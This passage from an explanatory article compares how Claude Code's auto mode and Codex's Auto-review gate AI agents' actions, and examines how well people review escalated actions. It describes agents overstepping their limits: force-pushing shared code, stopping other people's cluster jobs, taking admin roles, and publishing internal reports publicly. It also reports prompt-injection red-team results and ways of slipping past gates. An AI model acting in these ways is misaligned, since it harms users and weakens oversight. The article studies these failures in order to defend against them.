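| Artificial data leaks let through (false accepts) | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check released about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast filter had flagged. It also released about 11% of the overeager ones, which raised false accepts from 6.6% to 17%.

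The gate missed nine of the 52 actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. Under the rule for thresholds with a guarantee, a gate tested on 52 cases would have to miss none of them to be certified as having a false-accept rate of at most 5%.

Each of Anthropic's 52 cases is an action that somebody noticed, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody spotted, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too. The engineers also used the same cases to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier receives. Both facts suggest that the gate would miss more than 17% of new cases, although nobody can tell from these figures how many more.

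Anthropic considers 17% a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In the company's later experiment, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human approvers did, so the number of people who review that carefully may be small.

### Why most blocks are false alarms

Even with a false-reject rate of 0.4%, the probability that a blocked action is dangerous depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

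Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The gate blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, and 83% of the 10 dangerous ones, or about 8. About 40 of the 48 blocks are therefore false alarms.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 98% |
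| 10 | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 32% |

The gate is equally accurate in every row. In the middle row, it prevented eight of ten dangerous actions and caused 40 retries. A user who finds that five blocks in six were unnecessary might still conclude that the gate is poor and start overriding it.

The same arithmetic shows why the reasoning check is useful even though it lets through more of the dangerous actions. Youden's J, which weights both error rates equally, falls from 0.85 to 0.83 when the check is added. But harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so in 10,000 actions the check prevents about 809 false rejects and adds about one false accept. Using the fast filter alone would make sense only if one dangerous action did more harm than about 780 unnecessary blocks. A dangerous action might well do that much harm if the agent can delete a company's live database,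 and the company could then use a stricter gate for that agent.

Base rates also make it hard to judge a gate by how often it blocks actions. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the March rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing a false reject. To tell whether the classifier is useful, Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

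### Mistaking a related request for consent

The same command can be right in one session and harmful in another. Deleting ten branches is fine if the user named those ten and asked to delete them. The classifier therefore has to assess whether the user authorized the particular action, as well as how dangerous it is.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent attempted a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy and can erase other people's work. The classifier treated the general request as permission for that specific action. It also treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. The engineers reworded the instructions, but no version they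 tried prevented more harm than it caused by blocking additional actions.

An insurer would have the same problem with an agent that can pay claims. If a handler writes "sort out the Smith claim", the agent may reasonably read the file and calculate a payout. It is much less clear that the handler has authorized a $4,000 transfer.

The current rules define consent more strictly. Anthropic's documentation divides blocked actions into two groups. Hard denials, such as sending secrets outside the company, apply even if the user asks for the action. Soft denials are lifted if the user's message directly and specifically describes what the agent is about to do. "Clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Some rules require the user to name specific details, such as both the destructive operation and its target.

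Some independent evidence supports asking users to be specific. *Explicit authorization scope* tested checkers on the same recorded actions under two versions of the user's request, and the checkers did better when the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. Specific requests improve the gate without changing the model, but users have to anticipate what an agent might try.

Users can also withhold consent. If someone writes "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks pushes until a later message lifts the ban. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But in a long session, Claude Code shortens the conversation to save space and may remove the message that set the ban. A user who needs the ban to last can write it as a fixed rule, which Claude Code checks before it consults the classifier.

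User consent is harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions appear where the second agent would normally see a user's message, so every task looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also checks the second agent's full record at the end, but a problem found then only adds a warning to the results.

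A gate based on consent is unlikely to block a harmful action if the user asked for it, whether out of carelessness or because somebody deceived them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on what the agent can reach will help in that case. For example, an agent can't leak a password stored outside the part of the computer it can access.

### Auto mode since March

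Auto mode in Claude Code began as an option for people who disliked being asked to approve actions. Anthropic made it the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or their company has chosen otherwise. The gate therefore now reviews the agent's actions for users who may never have considered the alternatives.

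Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three examples of actions the gate has stopped inside the company. One agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another was about to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have ended other people's training runs on hundreds of chips. A third had to set up read-only access to billing records and chose a role with full administrative control.

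Before the change, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the gate with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure combines attacks Anthropic had studied with others it had never received. In the second group, the adjusted gate caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of this group too, the adjustment would have lowered the miss rate by 6 percentage points through new catches and raised it by nearly 2 through new misses. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything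 the agent would attempt unprompted. It also can't be compared with the 17% from March, which was based on real overeager actions. *How we contain Claude across products* still puts the share of overeager actions caught at about 83%.

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. The difference may not be due to auto mode, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Because the comparison covered only flagged sessions, these rates also don't show how common such harm is overall.

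Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists design questions that the tests left open. One is when a gate should step in if an agent writes a harmful change into a file and releases it an hour later. Blocking the write will stop many changes that would never have done harm, while waiting for the release leaves only one chance to catch the harmful one. Another question is how to get informed consent from users whose agents run for hours or days.

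### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer's operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent by default has no network access and can usually act only within the current project. It works without asking inside those limits and needs approval only to go outside them, for instance to download something or edit a file elsewhere.

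In auto-review, a second agent takes the user's place in approving or denying actions that the sandbox doesn't allow. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

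| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without review | Reading, and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer receives | User's messages, proposed actions, standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, actions and their results |
| After a block | Usually a fixed text | A written reason |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
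| At the limit | Asks the user, if there is one | Stops the agent's current turn |

The two designs differ most in what the reviewer receives. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. It could therefore check whether a job belongs to the user, which Anthropic's classifier often can't. The drawback is that it reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions with the same model.

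OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on blocks also work differently in long sessions. OpenAI's limit is ten denials in the last 50 reviews, so only recent denials count, however long the agent has been running. Anthropic's limit is 20 denials over the whole session, so occasional false rejects will eventually reach it if the session is long enough.

In both products, the user can overrule a block. In Codex, the user's approval covers one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer assesses the action again, taking that approval into account. The reviewer can still block the action if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

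According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer in Codex can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that employees had approved, which implies a false-reject rate of 0.9%. Some employees had probably approved requests without much thought, so a few of the rejections may have been correct. The reviewer let through 9.7% of artificial overeager actions and 0.7% of artificial prompt-injection cases in which the attacker tried to run code or take data. The 9.7% rate doesn't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode, whose rate was 17%, because OpenAI wrote its test cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions.

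Outside testers have got past both gates, and neither company offers its gate as a guarantee. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs compared the two products for Anthropic on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, trying each ten times. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But with auto mode off, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so the result reflects the models more than the gates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

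It is unclear whether a stronger model would make a better reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intention. *Explicit authorization scope* found that a stronger checker didn't reduce the number of misses for Codex or for Qwen Code, a similar product. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 when Claude Opus 5.5 did the checking, but only because Opus refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False rejects on 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

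Claude Code's classifier never receives ordinary edits inside the project, and OpenAI's reviewer never receives actions that the sandbox permits. An agent could therefore damage the project's files, or introduce a fault that does harm only after the software is released, without review by either system. Other checks, such as tests and a person's review of the finished code, have to catch those errors.

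Some regular users of auto mode still don't let it approve certain actions. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Gusto approves each step by hand when the agent is working on live systems, and that a manager at the health company Garner has set auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Claude Code supports this with rules that make it always ask the user before a chosen kind of action, whatever the classifier would have decided.

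## How well people review what they are sent

When Claude Code's auto mode has blocked too many actions, it prompts the user to decide. The insurer's gate sends 150 of every 1,000 claims to a handler. Both designs rely on people to catch errors, and in 2026 Anthropic measured how often people do.

For its August article on making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

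Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand side of the table matters most to anyone who wants a person to review what an automated check allows. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused six, or 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Testers and classifier tended to miss the same commands, as different models also do. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would therefore have cut the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

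Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of drop, but it can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. If people who click quickly also get through more requests, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

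### Does the result carry over to real work?

The testers weren't working on their own code. A developer whose database is at risk has more reason to read a command and knows better what it would destroy. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and most developers see a clearly dangerous command far less often than once a session. Nobody knows whether, overall, developers would review commands better or worse than the testers did.

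Because each person was given only one planted command, the experiment also can't show whether everybody catches one command in seven or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. An insurer would want to know which is true, because in the second case it could use tests to choose its handlers.

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones, so the catch rate alone doesn't measure judgement. Leaving out the false refusals probably makes the testers look better than they were, if anything. Even if they never refused a harmless command, they would be about as useful as the one-in-seven handler, whose reviews weren't worthwhile.

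Anthropic sells the product, designed the test and used the result to justify changing the product, which is a good reason to want somebody else to repeat the test. Still, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode, and I doubt the choice of commands or testers explains all of that difference. I would treat the experiment as strong evidence that routine permission requests are a weak check, but as weak evidence for the exact size of the gap.

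Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded the next day. He accepted that people who must constantly click "OK" won't keep an agent safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on those attacks. For example, a software package's instructions could tell the agent to prepare for tests by downloading files with a tool that steals data. Willison plans to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

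Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions by hand when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The 13.6% catch rate does not necessarily contradict this advice, because the experiment tested only people answering fifty requests in an unfamiliar system, which is a different job from checking three commands on a system they know well.

### Reading the approval rates

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic suggests that many of them approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous request and no others approves 99.9%, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Many of the 3% that users reject are probably harmless requests they wanted done differently. *Let the Agent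 Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They engage more with a plan than with a single command. But rejecting a plan is often a way to ask for changes, so this rate doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step.

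Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People who switch off approval requests may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That works for mistakes that unfold slowly, but not for those that do their damage at once, such as deleting a database.

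People who carefully review an agent's code aren't necessarily careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who weren't (43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits, and the sample wasn't representative of developers in general.

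Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to measuring harm in real work. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. The model that graded the sessions counted harm as serious from 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, which could distort the comparison, and so could the flagging. If the safety systems flag sessions in which auto mode blocked something, those sessions increase the auto mode total without adding any harm.

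The gap between manual approval and auto mode is also much smaller in these sessions than in the experiment. Testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did, while manually approved sessions had 2.6 times the rate of serious harm. The two ratios measure different things, but the second gives some reason to doubt that ordinary users do as badly compared with auto mode as the testers did.

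### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. A handler might overlook a missing receipt because the model's output didn't include it, or follow the model's recommendation to pay even though the file contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. People also monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, such as when a programmer answers permission requests in the middle of a project.

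Automated aids can make the most skilled reviewers worse. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the software.

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) recounts an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Giving the radiologists its predictions didn't improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. Telling them to trust the tool less would have made that problem worse.

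Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for targets missed a much larger share of the targets when few images contained one. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report one.

Some of this is reasonable, because a suspicious payment is less likely to be wrong when errors are rare. For the insurer, approving a wrong payment costs $100 and stopping a right one costs $20, so a handler should stop a payment if the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in six. Suppose the handler notices an oddly worded invoice, and such invoices are ten times as common among wrong payments as among right ones. The chance that this payment is wrong is 91% if half of all payments are wrong, 53% if 10% are, and 9% if 1% are. In the last case, the handler should approve the payment despite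 the invoice.

A better model can make its reviewers worse at catching errors, because it gives them fewer to find. A gate that escalates doubtful cases helps by raising the share of errors among the outputs they review. In the insurer's count of 1,000 claims, 10% of all outputs were wrong, compared with 29% of the escalated ones.

Alarm fatigue sets in when most warnings turn out to be false. Hospital staff who hear false alarms all day respond more slowly or turn the alarms down. A handler whose "suspicious" queue consists mostly of legitimate claims will likewise learn to discount the label.

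The last mechanism is anchoring, in which the first figure or verdict a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. The Transmitter describes an experiment that gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The altered prices influenced the agents' valuations as heavily as students'. The students admitted being influenced, but the agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property's features and their own experience.

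### Experts who followed a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a test of whether experts still make their own decisions when an agent does most of the work. The underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes how 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what caused what from data) used Claude Code to analyse a farm advice programme. The specialists then had to recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

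The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure farms' output per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists didn't know about the coin toss.

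They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The four coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's direct arguments for one of the two recommendations had no statistically clear effect. Its influence seems to have come mainly through the choices of method, which a manager reading only the recommendation would be unlikely to question.

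More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A reviewer's written justification is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer reached the decision independently.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that could be done wrong. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The sample was small and the cooperative was fictional. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen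 dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that timing.

Many insurance decisions are like this. If a damaged sofa could reasonably be worth $400 or $600, a handler will probably confirm whichever figure they see first. The handler's agreement then adds little to the model's verdict.

Researchers can't always tell anchoring from a sensible change of mind. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two people settled cases in which AI models and earlier human labels disagreed about whether a summary contained unsupported claims. They could see the models' verdicts and reasons. When both models contradicted the earlier label, they sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other. They didn't follow the models blindly, since on the first dataset they accepted only one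 of the 12 verdicts that GPT-5 Mini alone gave. But no second group judged the same cases unaided, so nobody can tell how many of the new labels were corrections. Both adjudicators also co-wrote the paper.

### Where reviewers do better

Reviewers do much better when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made the automatic checks fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. In earlier interviews for the same project, one person recalled starting to check more carefully because an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

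Expertise can help people who are willing to work more slowly. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less. A company that measures reviewers by how many cases they close would penalize the experts.

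How well people review requests also depends on what they are shown. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested 80 volunteers on requests from an agent. In one case, the user had said to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send them a file called "report.csv". The recipient was approved and the file name was harmless, but the agent had built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four displays and judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

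| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect stated in a sentence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

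Reviewers with more information clearly made better decisions, though they took about twice as long and refused slightly more harmless requests. The last display's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. It had no advantage on requests where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with either display.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the requests were different. Reviewing was also the volunteers' only task, they made just 12 decisions, and half the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare, so an insurer that copies the display shouldn't expect to catch 76% of errors.

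Most products give reviewers far less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the typical request in a production system is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the program does.

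Reviewers can also be shown too much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long records of an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues note that a redesigned display in that study helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

### Remedies

A handler who decides a claim before seeing the model's verdict can't be anchored by it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that make people think before accepting AI advice, such as asking for their own decision first, reduced overreliance, but people liked those designs less.

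However, reviewers who make an initial judgement can still be swayed by the model if they are free to change their minds. In the coin-toss study, specialists who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed. The insurer should therefore record the handler's first verdict and have somebody else settle any conflict with the model.

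Deciding a claim from scratch also takes longer than checking an answer. If the extra time tripled the cost of a review to $15, the handler would have to be almost perfect for the review to be worth paying for on the insurer's usual figures. Blind review makes more sense for large claims and for audit samples, where the purpose is to get an independent judgement.

An insurer can test its handlers by slipping claims with known errors into their queue, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The software has to intercept these claims before any money is paid. Planted cases measure how many errors each handler catches, which approval rates can't do. They also make errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again.

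A few planted claims won't give a precise catch rate. A handler who catches 16 of 20 has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. The planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones, and ideally come from past audits. Otherwise handlers may learn to spot only artificial mistakes. The insurer also has to track how many good claims handlers stop, or they could score well by refusing everything.

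**Agents can ask for fewer, larger decisions.** Some ask the user to approve a plan once instead of each step. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. Nobody has shown that they catch more harmful actions that way. Reviewing a plan also can't reveal a later departure from it, such as the file of raw invoices.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who became more likely to approve with each request. Sending them fewer requests made the system safer only if the remaining requests were the ones that mattered. In the same tests, an attacker could avoid needing approval by splitting a payment into amounts too small to trigger a request, unless the system also limited the total. An insurer that lets small claims through unreviewed likewise needs a limit on each customer's total.

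*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need, and that companies should plan for this. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described their own coding skills as "getting rusty". An insurer could have each claims handler decide some claims every week without the model. The insurer could also use these blind verdicts in its audit, by comparing them with the model's.

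## Designing the path from gate to person

How well a handler reviews a claim depends partly on what the insurer decides in advance: which claims to escalate, what to show the handler, what to do if nobody answers and how many handlers to employ.

### What should trigger a review

A trigger is a condition that makes the gate escalate a case. The insurer could use any of these six, and each misses some errors.

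| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The score is below 0.90 | Errors with a high score |
| Disagreement | One run of three returns "deny" | Errors that all the runs share |
| High stakes | The payout is above $4,000 | Many small wrong payments |
| Irreversibility | The money can't be recovered once sent | Reversible mistakes that nobody notices |
| Unfamiliar input | The policy is newer than the calibration claims | Errors on ordinary claims |
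| Legal duty | The law requires a person to decide | Errors in all other decisions |

Confidence alone isn't enough, because a model can misread an exclusion clause and still give its verdict a high score. Raising the threshold is an expensive way to catch such errors. When the insurer calibrated its gate on 500 claims, a threshold of 0.90 let through eight errors and one of 0.98 let through one. The stricter threshold would send another 160 claims to handlers, which would cost $800 at $5 per review. Catching the seven additional errors would save at most $700, at $100 per error.

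Stated confidence can also be misleading. In Lail's experiment with weighted dice, the judge tended to be slightly more confident when its errors were larger, and escalating its least confident predictions did no better than escalating at random. The task was artificial, and random variation made the escalation rules hard to compare. But the judge's stated confidence also didn't track its errors on real sentence pairs, where it averaged above 90 out of 100.

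The insurer therefore needs triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence in its own answer. Ordinary code can check the payout and whether it is reversible. Unfamiliarity is harder to measure. Lail's method converts each text to a list of numbers and calculates its distance from texts that people have already labelled. This helped in simulations, but the real sentence pairs were all about equally unfamiliar to the judge, so they couldn't be used to test it. A simpler start is to escalate any claim whose damage type or policy version doesn't appear in the calibration set.

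### Sorting an agent's actions by risk

For agents, the main trigger for human review is usually the kind of action. The Amazon Web Services security page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that companies let agents read data without approval and require one reviewer for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers. The rules should also account for circumstances, such as an unusual hour or a burst of requests.

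AWS's reliability page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, is more permissive than its security page. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, and so do medium-risk ones, but the system notifies an operator of the medium-risk ones. Only high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. For example, an agent's correction to the spelling of a customer's street would need a reviewer under the security page but not under the reliability page.

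The reliability page's approach suits the insurer better for small corrections, because a stream of trivial requests would tire its handlers. But a notification doesn't stop the action, so the insurer should rely on notifications only for changes it can undo. It also has to consider what a change makes possible, because an agent can easily restore a customer's old bank details, but by then a payment may have gone to the new account.

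AWS's security page also recommends that fixed rules make the final decision on an action's risk, with a language model's opinion as only an additional input, because planted text could mislead the model. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, by contrast, fixed rules or a sandbox settle the easy cases and a language model decides most of the rest. A coding agent can run too many different commands for anyone to write a rule for each. An insurer's agent may have only a dozen possible actions, so the insurer can follow AWS's advice.

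### Learning when to escalate

With enough labelled cases, a company can train a program to combine several signals. Bachar and colleagues did this for content moderation. Their language models could label a text or video as breaking a rule or not, or label the evidence inconclusive or the rule unclear. A simple statistical model then used these labels, the token probabilities and the stated confidence to estimate the chance that the language model was right.

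The two extra answers are meant to expose some confident errors, since a model may give a wrong label a high probability when the rule is vague. They also help decide where to send a case. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear rules to improve the guidelines. But a senior reviewer can't judge a video from a missing transcript, so in some of these cases somebody needs to find the evidence first.

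For all seven language models tested on English texts, the trained program ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any single token-probability signal did. The improvement ranged from almost nothing to about 10 percentage points. On short videos in 12 languages, the program did better for three models and slightly or substantially worse for six.

The program can also escalate too little. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it escalated only 20 of about 300 videos. The test set contained 45 errors, so the program missed at least 25, even if every video it escalated contained an error. These tests used stored datasets and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. An insurer that trains such a program should compare it with a plain threshold on its own claims before relying on it.

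### Who reviews the case and what they see

A doubtful medical bill should go to someone who understands medical bills, and a gap in the policy's wording should go to someone with the authority to interpret it. If the only problem is a missing receipt, the system can ask the customer for it without involving a handler. The reviewer shouldn't have a personal reason to approve claims, such as a target for the number closed.

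Both AWS pages recommend showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences. The security page adds the sources of the data, and the reliability page adds the history of what the agent did. For a $4,000 payment, the insurer's screen might show:

- **The exact action:** pay $4,000 to the account ending in 311.
- **The consequence:** the insurer can't recall the transfer after 5 p.m.
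- **The reason for review:** the customer changed the bank details yesterday.
- **The evidence:** the plumber's invoice and the relevant clause, open at the right page.
- **The competing outputs:** two runs returned "pay", and one returned "deny" because of a clause on gradual leaks.

The screen should show the evidence before the recommendation, because opening with a persuasive case for paying is likely to produce approvals, as the coin-toss study suggests. The system should also save a copy of what the handler saw, because an auditor needs it to judge the decision fairly.

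### The answers a reviewer can give

Besides approving or refusing an output, a handler should be able to correct it, ask for more information or pass the case to a colleague. With only "approve" and "refuse", a handler who finds a correct verdict with the wrong amount has to accept the error or throw away useful work. A corrected output is a new candidate output, so it has to go back through the automatic checks. Otherwise, a handler who mistypes $4,000 as $40,000 could bypass the policy limit.

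An approval should cover one exact action. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient afterwards, it needs a new approval.

Some systems also let the reviewer approve similar future actions in advance. Under AWS's security guidance, this is acceptable for routine work if each permission is narrow and the company can revoke it. The riskiest actions should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. "Pay this garage up to $200 for windscreen repairs until the end of the month" is a narrow permission. AWS advises against broad ones such as "Approve all payments to garages", which would remove the reviewer from a whole class of decisions.

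### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be ill, asleep or busy with other cases. AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the system contacts a second reviewer or a manager, or falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. The system should never treat a lack of response as approval, because an attacker or a faulty agent could then get an action approved by waiting until reviewers have gone home.

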